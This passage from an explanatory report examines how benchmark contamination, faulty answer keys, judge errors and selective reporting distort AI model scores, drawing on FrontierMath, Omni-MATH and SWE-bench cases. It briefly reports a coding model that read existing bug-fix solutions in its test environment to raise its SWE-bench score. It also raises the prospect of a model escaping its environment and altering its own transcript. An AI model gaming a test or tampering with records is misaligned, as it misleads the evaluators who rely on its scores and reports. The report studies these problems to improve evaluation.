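*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to models with seven billion parameters and a selection of multilingual benchmarks. With a threshold of 0.001, it found contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma. Some of these results could be false alarms. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that has never seen it may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

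The test requires access to the model's probabilities and a benchmark whose questions are in arbitrary order. It misses questions that appeared in the training data singly or in a different order, as they would if they leaked through forum posts. Later training can also weaken the signal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback erases the likelihood patterns that older detectors use.

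### Newer detectors on 25 models

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three newer detection methods on 25 models. They knew the training data of most of the models, so they could check the methods' results.

*LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect questions with similar questions that the model has certainly never seen. It combines several weak signs of familiarity, such as how well the model predicts each text, and tests whether the suspect set looks more familiar overall. When no unseen set exists, *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* trains a small model to write one. *CoDeC* shows the model one question from a benchmark before another. This usually raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar material, so CoDeC treats a drop in confidence as a sign of memorisation.

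The methods gave the correct result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. In the first experiment, each method judged 32 combinations of model and dataset. In half of them, the model had trained on the dataset. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 right. CoDeC flagged all 32 as contaminated, so it got 16 right. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12 right, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a text generator that wrote convincingly. With far more text, it got 23 right.

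The second experiment used OLMo 2, an open model that had trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on the other five question sets in the experiment. LLM Dataset Inference also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had not trained on, probably because they differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison. The three methods got 12, 13 and 9 of the 18 cases right, although the second could not run on three of them. Answering "not trained" every time would have got 15 right.

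Zarzecki and colleagues then examined commercial models whose training data is secret. LLM Dataset Inference flagged Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 as trained on GSM8K's training questions but did not flag Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They inferred that Google probably had not trained Gemma 3 on those questions. Nobody outside the companies can check these results, and a positive result would not show wrongdoing, since GSM8K's makers published its training questions for people to train on. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the methods may behave differently on today's leading models.

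*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers, identified eight types of assumption behind their detection methods, and tested three of them. Detectors based on those three could do about as badly as random guessing on pre-training data. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) found that no technique or combination of techniques reliably separated contaminated from clean mathematics problems. Mathis also found that contamination produced only modest gains at particular difficulty levels and was unlikely to be the main cause of models' recent progress in mathematics.

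### New and altered questions

Researchers can also measure the inflation directly by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that in an early experiment with GSM8K, Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct, Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 7B and other models scored as much as 10 percent higher on GSM8K than on the new problems.

A parallel test works on closed models because it needs only their replies, but it is hard to write new questions that match the originals in difficulty. If every model's score drops by the same amount, the new questions may be harder, or every model may have seen the old ones. A much larger drop in one model than in the others is stronger evidence of contamination. According to *LastingBench* (2025), a similar method called ConStat compares performance on the suspect benchmark with performance on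 a reference benchmark and looks for gains that do not carry over.

Small benchmarks make the comparison imprecise. If Alder-3 scored 81% on LabChem's 250 questions and 75% on 250 new ones, the six-point drop could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points either way.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *PaCoST* (2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers to the original questions with its confidence on closely matched altered versions. It sampled 400 questions from each large benchmark and found that every benchmark showed signs of contamination for at least one model. Some models showed signs of contamination on four of the six benchmarks, while one showed no significant signs. The test requires a good measure of confidence, and it can miss a model that learned a question so well that it is just as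 confident about the altered version.

Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring and reporting both results with their uncertainty. A large drop in score then suggests that the model relied on familiar wording or patterns, but it doesn't show whether the model was trained on the original questions or on many similar ones.

### Can garbled questions reveal memory?

In March, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried a more unusual alteration in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. They gave 12 models the same 100 multiple-choice questions through a relay. In the clean condition, one copy of the model read the question and passed it on as fully as possible, and a second copy answered from that message alone. In the noisy conditions, one to nine copies each deleted part of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy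 received all their messages together.

Garbling a question should make it harder, so Song and colleagues reasoned that if scores repeatedly rose above the clean result, the fragments were probably prompting the model to remember the benchmark. Across 12 models and nine noisy conditions, scores rose in 62 of the 108 runs. With eight garbled messages, 10 of the 12 models beat their clean scores. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score by one to seven points in all nine conditions, while DeepSeek-Chat beat its own in only one.

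The results are only weak evidence of contamination. Nine partial messages may together contain more of the question than one imperfect full message, so a model that had never seen the benchmark could also improve. In addition, all nine noisy scores for a model are compared with a single clean run. If that run scored a few points low by chance, which is common with 100 questions, the model could appear to improve in all nine comparisons.

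Some runs probably failed for technical reasons. Qwen3.5-35B scored 16% in the clean condition, 0% with six, seven or eight messages, and 42% with nine. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0% in five conditions, then 54% in the next. Random answers would get some multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the software could not read the answers or the relay broke. These two models also account for 37 of the 64 net improvements in the nine-message condition. A fairer trial would run the same procedure on newly written questions, which the models can't have memorized, and check whether the gains disappear.

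### Splitting questions by date

If a benchmark keeps adding questions, a tester can compare a model's scores on questions published before its training ended with its scores on later ones. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests that the model had seen the earlier ones. Jimenez and colleagues did this with SWE-bench issues from before and after 2023, and other researchers have used new competition problems.

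Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions depends on knowing when its training ended, a date that developers report and outsiders can't verify. Later rounds of training can also add newer material, and web access makes the date almost irrelevant. Angulo and colleagues cite research showing that just reformatting the questions can create or remove the difference in scores, so they treat a split by date as evidence, not proof. New questions can also be harder than old ones, or follow patterns the model has trained on many times.

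LabChem can't use this test at all. The university group published all 250 questions on the same day two years ago.

### Reading the transcripts

The evidence of acquired contamination is in the record of the run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an example. IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then discovered that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had read the existing solutions there. By then, its score had attracted attention for several days.

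Evaluators can review transcripts without the training data or the developer's help, because they have the records of their own runs. They can look for searches of a project's history, visits to pages that reprint the questions, and reasoning that shows where an answer came from. Benchmark makers can also plant a marker in the answer key to make it easier to notice when a model has retrieved the key.

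Reviewers see only what the transcript records, so they can't tell whether an answer that appears without explanation came from memory or calculation. A model that escapes its environment might also alter the transcript, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately, from outside. Reviewing thousands of long transcripts also takes time, and using another model to review them adds another fixed input.

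### Why a clean result proves little

The best-known summary of the field is a review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, published at a 2026 workshop on evaluating language generation. According to Landgrebe and Smith, it concluded that no existing detection method is reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith have a stake in that conclusion, since they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible and that benchmark scores are poor evidence against them. But Zarzecki and colleagues, who were not defending that thesis, got results consistent with the review's conclusion.

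A detector can therefore find nothing either because a benchmark is clean or because the detector is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula that helps to separate the two. Suppose that a tester checks *m* questions. Let *e* be the difference between the detector's average reading on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its readings on unseen ones. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest leaked share that the detector will catch four times out of five is about

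*α* = 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

LabChem has 250 questions, so for a detector with an *e* of 0.5, the smallest detectable share of leaked questions is 2.486 / (0.5 × 15.8), or about 31%. A leak half that size would make a model with a true ability of 77% score 81%, and by the same approximation the detector would miss it about two times in three. That four-point gain is larger than Alder-3's lead over Birch-2. Detecting a 5% leak with this detector would require almost 10,000 questions.

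These numbers are only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues tested the formula's recommended sample sizes in nine settings that had passed their validity checks and found them wrong in all nine, because the approximation is inaccurate for small samples. They got better results by simulating the planned test in advance. The formula also needs the value of *e*, which testers can estimate only from questions they know the model has or has not seen. For most commercial models they have to guess, as *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiments.

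The value of *e* depends on how the questions leaked. Shihab and colleagues added benchmark questions to the training data of a small model and then looked for traces. Exact copies left the strongest signal, paraphrases a weaker one and questions with shuffled words the weakest. A detector that works well on copied questions may therefore work poorly on reworded ones, which can also raise a score.

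A clean result is still weak evidence against a leak. Suppose someone thinks LabChem is equally likely to be clean or to have the smaller leak described above. The detector finds nothing in about 66% of the leaked cases and 95% of the clean ones. After a clean result, the probability of a leak falls from 50% to about 41%. A positive result would raise it to about 87%.

*EvalSafetyGap* points out that detectors can find past contamination but can't show that a clean benchmark will stay clean, since a later web crawl may collect it.

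### What do evaluators disclose?

Because outsiders can detect so little contamination, readers rely heavily on what evaluators report. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents: 12 model reports, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluations. The coders recorded which details accompanied the first capability score in each document's main text. The final rates cover 38 documents.

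The effort made to draw out the model's ability, such as the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts, was fully reported by 13% and partly reported by another 79%. A control for direct contamination was fully described by 5%, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. None of the 12 model reports mentioned direct contamination in connection with the score the coders examined, though a report might discuss it for a different benchmark, as Anthropic has done for SWE-bench.

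The coders agreed poorly. Their median kappa across the eight details was 0.21 (0 is no better than chance), and no detail scored above 0.35. Kappa falls sharply when nearly every document lacks a detail, so it overstates some of the disagreement. But the coders also disagreed about substance, especially whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test. The share of documents that fully reported a control for acquired contamination could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how those disputes are settled. An author of the study settled them and arrived at 5%. Full disclosure still seems rare for most of the other details, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

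Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every score. For each kind of contamination, the evaluator writes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Alder would have to enter "not controlled" for direct contamination unless it had searched its training data for LabChem's questions. For Birch-2, whose training data it has never seen, Alder would have to enter "unknown".

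## How are faulty questions and wrong answer keys found?

A model can solve a question it has never seen and still lose the point because the answer key is wrong. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent this, and it leaves fewer people able to spot the mistakes. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of 350 mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. All but twelve of the problems remain unpublished. Although mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of them in 2026.

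### From 5% to 42%

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the original checks. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, usually a large number or a complicated expression that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Expert reviewers looked for mistakes and ambiguity in every problem. Epoch AI then sent a random sample for a second review, which found errors in about one problem in 20.

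Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%, counting ambiguous questions, wrong answers and faulty checking programs. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the flagged problems. It released version 2 on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

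The errors occurred at all levels of difficulty. In Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, Epoch AI corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, which contains research-level problems, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed seven.

The early estimates were so low partly because reviewers can count only the errors they notice. If a second reviewer notices one faulty problem in eight, a benchmark with faults in 40% of its problems will appear to have faults in 5%. Mistakes in FrontierMath are easy to miss because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept its mistakes. A small slip can completely change a twelve-digit answer, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

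### How far did the scores rise?

Epoch AI reported that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. It did not give an average rise, but some models have Tier 4 scores on both versions:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% (8 of 48) | 32% (13 of 41) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 20% (8 of 41) |

The counts exclude the two public problems. GPT-5.2's first score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5 Pro's comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Both version 2 scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, which lists the 20% score under an OpenAI model released on 7 October 2025, apparently GPT-5 Pro.

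Removing seven problems explains only a small part of GPT-5.2's rise. Even if the model had failed all seven, removing them would raise its score from 17% to just under 20%. The other 12 points must come from corrected problems, different settings or luck in the new run.

The revision also makes progress since version 1 look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 in version 1. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on version 2 with 87% and 88%. The difference reflects both a better model and better questions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* makes a fairer comparison because it uses version 2 for both models. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, so Fable 5 leads by about five problems.

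### Mark the old answers or run the model again?

Epoch AI had made a much smaller correction in January. It found faults in two Tier 4 problems and corrected the old scores in two different ways, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

One fault was in the grader. The models had answered the right question, so Epoch AI could regrade their saved answers. It found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort had solved the problem.

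The other fault was in the problem statement. The saved answers were to the wrong question, so Epoch AI had to correct the statement and rerun the problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected version.

Marking saved answers again costs little and leaves the model's replies unchanged. A new run costs more, adds random variation, and requires the old model to still be available. Epoch AI's 10% cut-off was a reasonable way to save money because weaker models would rarely solve a Tier 4 problem, but it meant that only the stronger models could gain. One problem out of 48 is worth about two percentage points.

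Epoch AI also found an error in one of the public problems. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written, but the wording did not match what the problem's author had intended. Epoch AI fixed the wording and did not change the old scores, because it uses the public set only for illustration.

Long numerical answers are useful for finding faulty questions and wrong keys. If several models give the same twelve-digit number and the key lists another, the models almost certainly didn't guess. They may share a mistake in their reasoning, but there is a good chance that the question or the key is wrong. On a four-option test, by contrast, two models often pick the same wrong answer by chance.

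### Which questions should experts check first?

Few benchmark owners can afford to pay experts to solve every question again. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to decide which questions experts should check first. They look for questions that strong models tend to get wrong and weak models tend to get right.

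Their method starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the results should follow the *Rasch model* from psychological testing. The probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

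where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. A stronger model has a better chance on every item, whether the item is easy or hard. Models that get an item right should therefore tend to have higher total scores. The *item-total correlation* measures whether they do:

rⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, S) / (sd(Xⱼ) × sd(S))

Here Xⱼ records which models got item *j* right, S gives their total scores, Cov is the covariance, and sd is the standard deviation. Under the Rasch model, the correlation between Xⱼ and S must be positive, so a negative value is a reason to check the item.

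Suppose six models take LabChem. The answer key for item 112 gives a pH of 4.2, but the correct value is 4.7. In the table, 1 means the grader marked the answer correct.

| Model | Total score | Item 111 | Item 112 | Item 113 | Item 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 79% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 66% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 58% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
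| F | 52% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with total | | 0.62 | −0.64 | 0.65 | undefined |

A chemist checks item 112 first. The two best models lose the point, while the two weakest gain it by repeating the question-writer's mistake. Item 113 is as hard for these models as a faulty item might be, but only strong models solve it, so its correlation is positive. No model got item 114 right, so the correlation can't show whether it is very hard or has a wrong key.

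Truong and colleagues also compare each item with every other item. One measure averages an item's *tetrachoric correlations* with the others, which assume that each right or wrong mark comes from applying a cut-off to a hidden continuous scale. Another adds up the item's covariances with the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce. The three measures detect somewhat different faults, and none detects them all.

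The researchers ranked the items in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) wrongly presents 84% as the result across all nine. In GSM8K, the method found 16 invalid questions that an earlier manual revision had missed.

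Many of the faults are unrelated to the difficulty of the questions. On one GSM8K question about a total price, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread a seven as a three because the two Thai numerals look alike. Some MMLU questions lost their correct option when someone cut the choices from five to four.

The method needs results from many different models. With only six, a correlation of −0.64 could easily occur by chance. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from one developer often share training data and make the same mistakes. A sound item can also have a negative correlation if it tests an unusual skill. For example, a small model trained mainly on Thai might beat much stronger general models on a question about Thai grammar.

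This method would have been little use on FrontierMath at first. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems in 2024, so almost every item would have looked like item 114. As late as March 2026, 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems remained unsolved by any model. The method also misses a wrong key that strong models have memorised, because their answers match the key and the correlation looks normal.

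### Data, model or judge?

A model can lose a point because the question is faulty, because its answer is wrong, or because the *judge* (the model that grades the answer) makes a mistake. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 competition problems, in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

To produce the revised benchmark Omni-MATH-2, a mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 that a judge comparing final answers could not mark fairly. The tagged problems include 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that originally came with a picture, 54 that ask for an estimate and 25 that are unusable, for example because they are empty or duplicated. A few have more than one tag.

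One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but Omni-MATH does not include the figure. GPT-5's response was a request for the missing diagram, and the judge marked it wrong. GPT-5's responses to 28 of the 61 picture problems mentioned missing information. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, gave no credit for 27 of these responses, and GPT-5 mini, also used as a grader, gave no credit for any of the 28. Someone reading only the scores would count these responses as failures in mathematics.

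Ballon and colleagues then gave the 4,181 untagged problems to five models and had both judges mark every answer. Using GPT-5 mini instead of Omni-Judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the choice of judge changed one model's score by 12 points.

The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to faults in the benchmark, of which 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers and three were badly posed questions. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it did not recognise that two expressions were equal.

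One of the incomplete answer keys is for a problem about pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 81 + 4 is 85, or five times 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge marked it right for a bad reason.

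A judge with those instructions can't report a wrong key, no matter how good it is at mathematics. Comparing two judges still exposed some wrong keys, because the weaker judge didn't always follow the key. If 14% of all 338 disagreements come from faults in the benchmark, about 47 of the 4,181 problems are faulty, or 1%. The true number is probably higher, because Ballon and colleagues did not systematically check the reference answers, and the comparison misses a wrong key when both judges follow it.

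### Can AI models audit tests for AI models?

The reasons for using AI auditors are mostly practical. Specialists would need a very long time to solve all of FrontierMath again, while a strong model can attempt every problem many times. Truong and colleagues also found that a model can speed up simpler reviews. OpenAI's o1 read 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and some sample answers, then gave a short reason for each question it considered invalid. Its verdicts had 98% precision when people checked them. But about 28 of the 30 or so faults were in the grader, such as rejecting "$7.00", so the trial is only weak evidence that o1 can find a wrong answer to a hard problem.

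An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the test or the models that take it. If it makes the question-writer's mistake, it agrees with the wrong key and doesn't flag the question. The models under test may also make that mistake and gain undeserved points. An audit that checks only the questions models fail will miss these cases.

Using an AI model as the auditor may also push the answer key towards whatever AI models tend to answer. Suppose the model flags every question on which its answer differs from the key, and a tired reviewer accepts its answer without solving the problem. Some of the new answers in the key will be wrong, and other models that make the same mistakes will get credit for them. Scores rise after an audit like this, just as they do after a good one, so the higher scores on FrontierMath version 2 don't show that its corrections were right.

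Other evidence suggests that most of the problems the AI flagged were faulty. People reviewed the AI's findings before Epoch AI released new scores, and the final share of faulty problems was 42%, well above the third that the AI had flagged in May. The reviewers therefore did more than reject false alarms, although the AI may also have flagged more problems in the meantime. Epoch AI's release notes don't give the number of rejected flags, and outsiders can't check the private problems.

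Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on Tier 4, which means one model's answers match all 41 keys. If people worked out those keys independently, the match is strong evidence that the keys are correct, because the answers are hard to guess. It is weaker evidence for any key that reviewers took from another AI model.

Two safeguards would reduce these risks. A human reviewer can solve the problem before seeing the key or the model's answer, much as OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of each SWE-bench Pro task before reading the automated analysis. This is slow for research-level problems, but it matters most when the reviewer is about to change a key. A review process can also require auditors to give reasons that are easy to check. For instance, the pair (9, 2) proves that the Omni-MATH key is incomplete, and a person can confirm this without trusting an AI model.

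Evaluators should also have experts check a random sample of the questions that the AI did not flag, to estimate how many faults it missed. If the experts find faults in three of 50 such questions, about 6% of the other unflagged questions are probably faulty too.

Using auditors from several developers helps, provided that no model evaluates its own work. For difficult cases, Ballon and colleagues consulted a panel of five models, including GPT-5, whose answers were in dispute. Two mathematicians made the final decisions, which limits the problem. Human reviewers also need relevant expertise. In the Stanford study, a native speaker reviewed the Thai questions and two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical ones.

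Mathematics benchmarks can do without an answer key. In a newer benchmark, Epoch AI asks models for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. This removes the risk of a wrong answer in the key, but the problem statements can still be wrong. AI translated 18 of the benchmark's 68 problem statements into Lean, and Epoch AI warns that these translations may contain errors. If one does, a model could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

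### Why errors matter more near the top

Suppose a share *e* of the questions give no credit for a correct answer, and a model could solve a share *p* of all the questions if they were sound. If the faulty questions are no harder than the others, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *e*)

With faults in 42% of the questions, a model that could solve 90% of them if they were sound scores only 52%. A model that could solve 2% loses less than a point, much as SWE-bench's faulty tasks hardly affected the early models' scores.

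This formula fits the Tier 4 scores fairly well. If all 19 faulty problems were private and neither model got credit for them in version 1, GPT-5.2 solved eight of the 29 sound problems (28%) and GPT-5 Pro solved six (21%). They scored 32% and 20% on version 2. With so few problems, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Hidden errors can also distort forecasts. In October 2025 Epoch AI combined all the runs it had and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at least once, or 57%. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% even with many more runs of the same models. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

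Epoch AI later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the same share that no model had solved. The two groups may not contain the same problems, and some of the faulty problems may still have been solvable. But the faults could explain much of the apparent ceiling, so the forecast may have considerably underestimated those models.

The order of models on FrontierMath changed little, probably because most of their scores were too far apart for faulty questions to reverse it. Scores near the top of a benchmark are often closer, so the order there can depend on which models happen to match the wrong keys. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second after an earlier team removed the bad questions.

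### Why a corrected benchmark needs a new version number

Correcting LabChem's key raised Alder-3's score even though the model hadn't changed. If Epoch AI had corrected FrontierMath without changing the version number, a rival developer could have compared its new model's score on the corrected problems with GPT-5.2's old 17% and claimed a lead it hadn't earned. On a private benchmark, outsiders can't compare the old and new questions, so they depend on the version number to know that something has changed.

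A version number is most useful with a list of changes. Epoch AI moved FrontierMath to version 1.1.0 when it gave models ten times as much text to work with, and to 1.1.4 when it made the January corrections. The first update changed the setup and the second changed the test. Readers can't tell this from the version numbers alone, but Epoch AI's change log explains both updates. Epoch AI also keeps the version 1 results online, labeled "old", so readers can still check claims that rest on them.

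Each new version of a benchmark leaves some models with scores only on the old one. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a post in which Epoch AI says it had added version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models". Models outside that selection can be compared only on version 1, which still contains errors. Correcting problems in batches keeps the number of versions down, but it leaves known errors in use for longer. Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems within version 1 in January, when the effect on scores was small, and started a new version in June, when the effect was larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page listed no further corrections as of December 2026.

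Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark owners' reactions to the team's findings had been "mixed". Most agreed that benchmarks should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

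## Does agreement among developers make a score more trustworthy?

Agreement among developers makes a score more trustworthy only if they were likely to make different mistakes. Suppose five companies each run Birch-2 on LabChem and all get about 78%. Then probably none of them mistyped a setting or had a very lucky run. But all five marked the replies with the same answer key, so their agreement is no evidence that the key is right.

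### Five reports with one answer key

Each report's error has a common part, which is the same for every developer, and an individual part, which differs from one developer to the next. If the individual parts are independent of each other and of the common part, the variance of the average of *n* reports is

Var(average) = σ²(common) + σ²(individual) / *n*

where each σ is the typical size of that part of the error. Extra reports shrink only the second term.

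Suppose the common error is typically 4 points and the individual error 3. A single report then has an uncertainty of √(16 + 9), or 5 points. Averaging five reports reduces this only to √(16 + 9/5), or 4.2 points. Someone who assumed the five errors were independent would divide 5 by √5 and get 2.2. Averaging a thousand reports would still leave an uncertainty of about 4 points.

A reader can't see the problem from the reports alone. The five scores differ only because of their individual errors, so someone who estimated the uncertainty from their spread would get about 3/√5, or 1.3 points.

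Running a different test reduces uncertainty much more than repeating the same one. Suppose chemists write new questions with their own answer key, and the score from one run has an uncertainty of 5 points, from errors unrelated to LabChem's. Averaging that score with the mean of the five LabChem reports lowers the uncertainty to 3.3 points, which is lower than any number of further LabChem runs could bring it.

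Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, divide the error in a single score in a similar way. They write it as

*s*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + ξᵢ + εᵢ/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise, and *B* is the benchmark's validity. The bias includes contamination and tuning to the test. It can differ between models, and the common error is whatever part of it they share.

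The variance formula treats the common error as equally likely to be positive or negative. That is reasonable for a mistake in an answer key, but not for an error that developers are rewarded for making. If every developer's score is too high, the average is too high, and the formula doesn't measure by how much.

### Why would developers make the same errors?

Developers train on much of the same public text, so a single leaked answer can raise several companies' scores. OpenAI probed SWE-bench Verified and found traces of this kind of exposure in models from three competing companies.

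Developers also all want high benchmark scores. According to Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a leading score brings recognition, downloads, citations and trust. Each developer picks its own setup and has a reason to prefer the one that scores higher. Even honest teams may look harder for bugs after a low score than after a high one. If every team does this, their errors will differ in size, but most will inflate the scores.

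Shared habits can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* called some charts in xAI's release misleading, partly because they included results obtained with a Python tool on AIME, a competition that students take by hand. OpenAI has also reported AIME scores with tools. Two such scores could agree closely and both still overstate how well the models do the mathematics the competition was designed to test.

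Common errors also persist because no single developer gains much from fixing them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, whoever maintains a benchmark pays the whole cost of keeping it valid but receives only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose a proper check of LabChem's key would cost $40,000 and be worth $100,000 to all its users together, but only $20,000 to any one company. The check would be worthwhile, but no company would pay for it alone. Other parts of their paper use data from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators and would benefit from more spending on them, but this argument doesn't depend on that data.

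### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate scores to publish. Suppose Alder-3 and Birch-2 are equally good at everything, and chance makes the gap between their scores vary by about 3 points from one benchmark to the next. If Alder runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the five on which Alder-3 did best against Birch-2, its table will show an average lead of about 3.6 points. Birch can publish its own best five and show a similar lead over Alder.

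*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied which benchmarks developers highlight. It found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. AIME 2025, the most common, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

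For most of these benchmarks, the announcements give only one developer's scores, so there are no others to compare them with. Developers that use the same benchmark don't always agree on what it measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under categories such as reasoning or agentic skills.

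Developers also highlight benchmarks they made. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used for its own model, including ten that OpenAI itself created. More than half of the 36 came out in 2025.

None of this proves that developers are hiding bad results. The study includes models for images, audio and video as well as text, which call for different tests, and any new benchmark has to be used by one developer first. The study also leaves out model cards, the more technical documents that often contain further scores. To measure cherry-picking directly, researchers would need to know which benchmarks each developer ran but didn't report, and developers rarely publish that.

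### The best of ten equal models

Developers can select among versions of a model in the same way. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, whose scores differ only because of noise, and publishes the highest score. If the noise is normally distributed, the published score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the versions' true level. Testing more versions raises the published score further, though each one adds less than the last.

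This matters most on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength while allowing for the strength of its opponents. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

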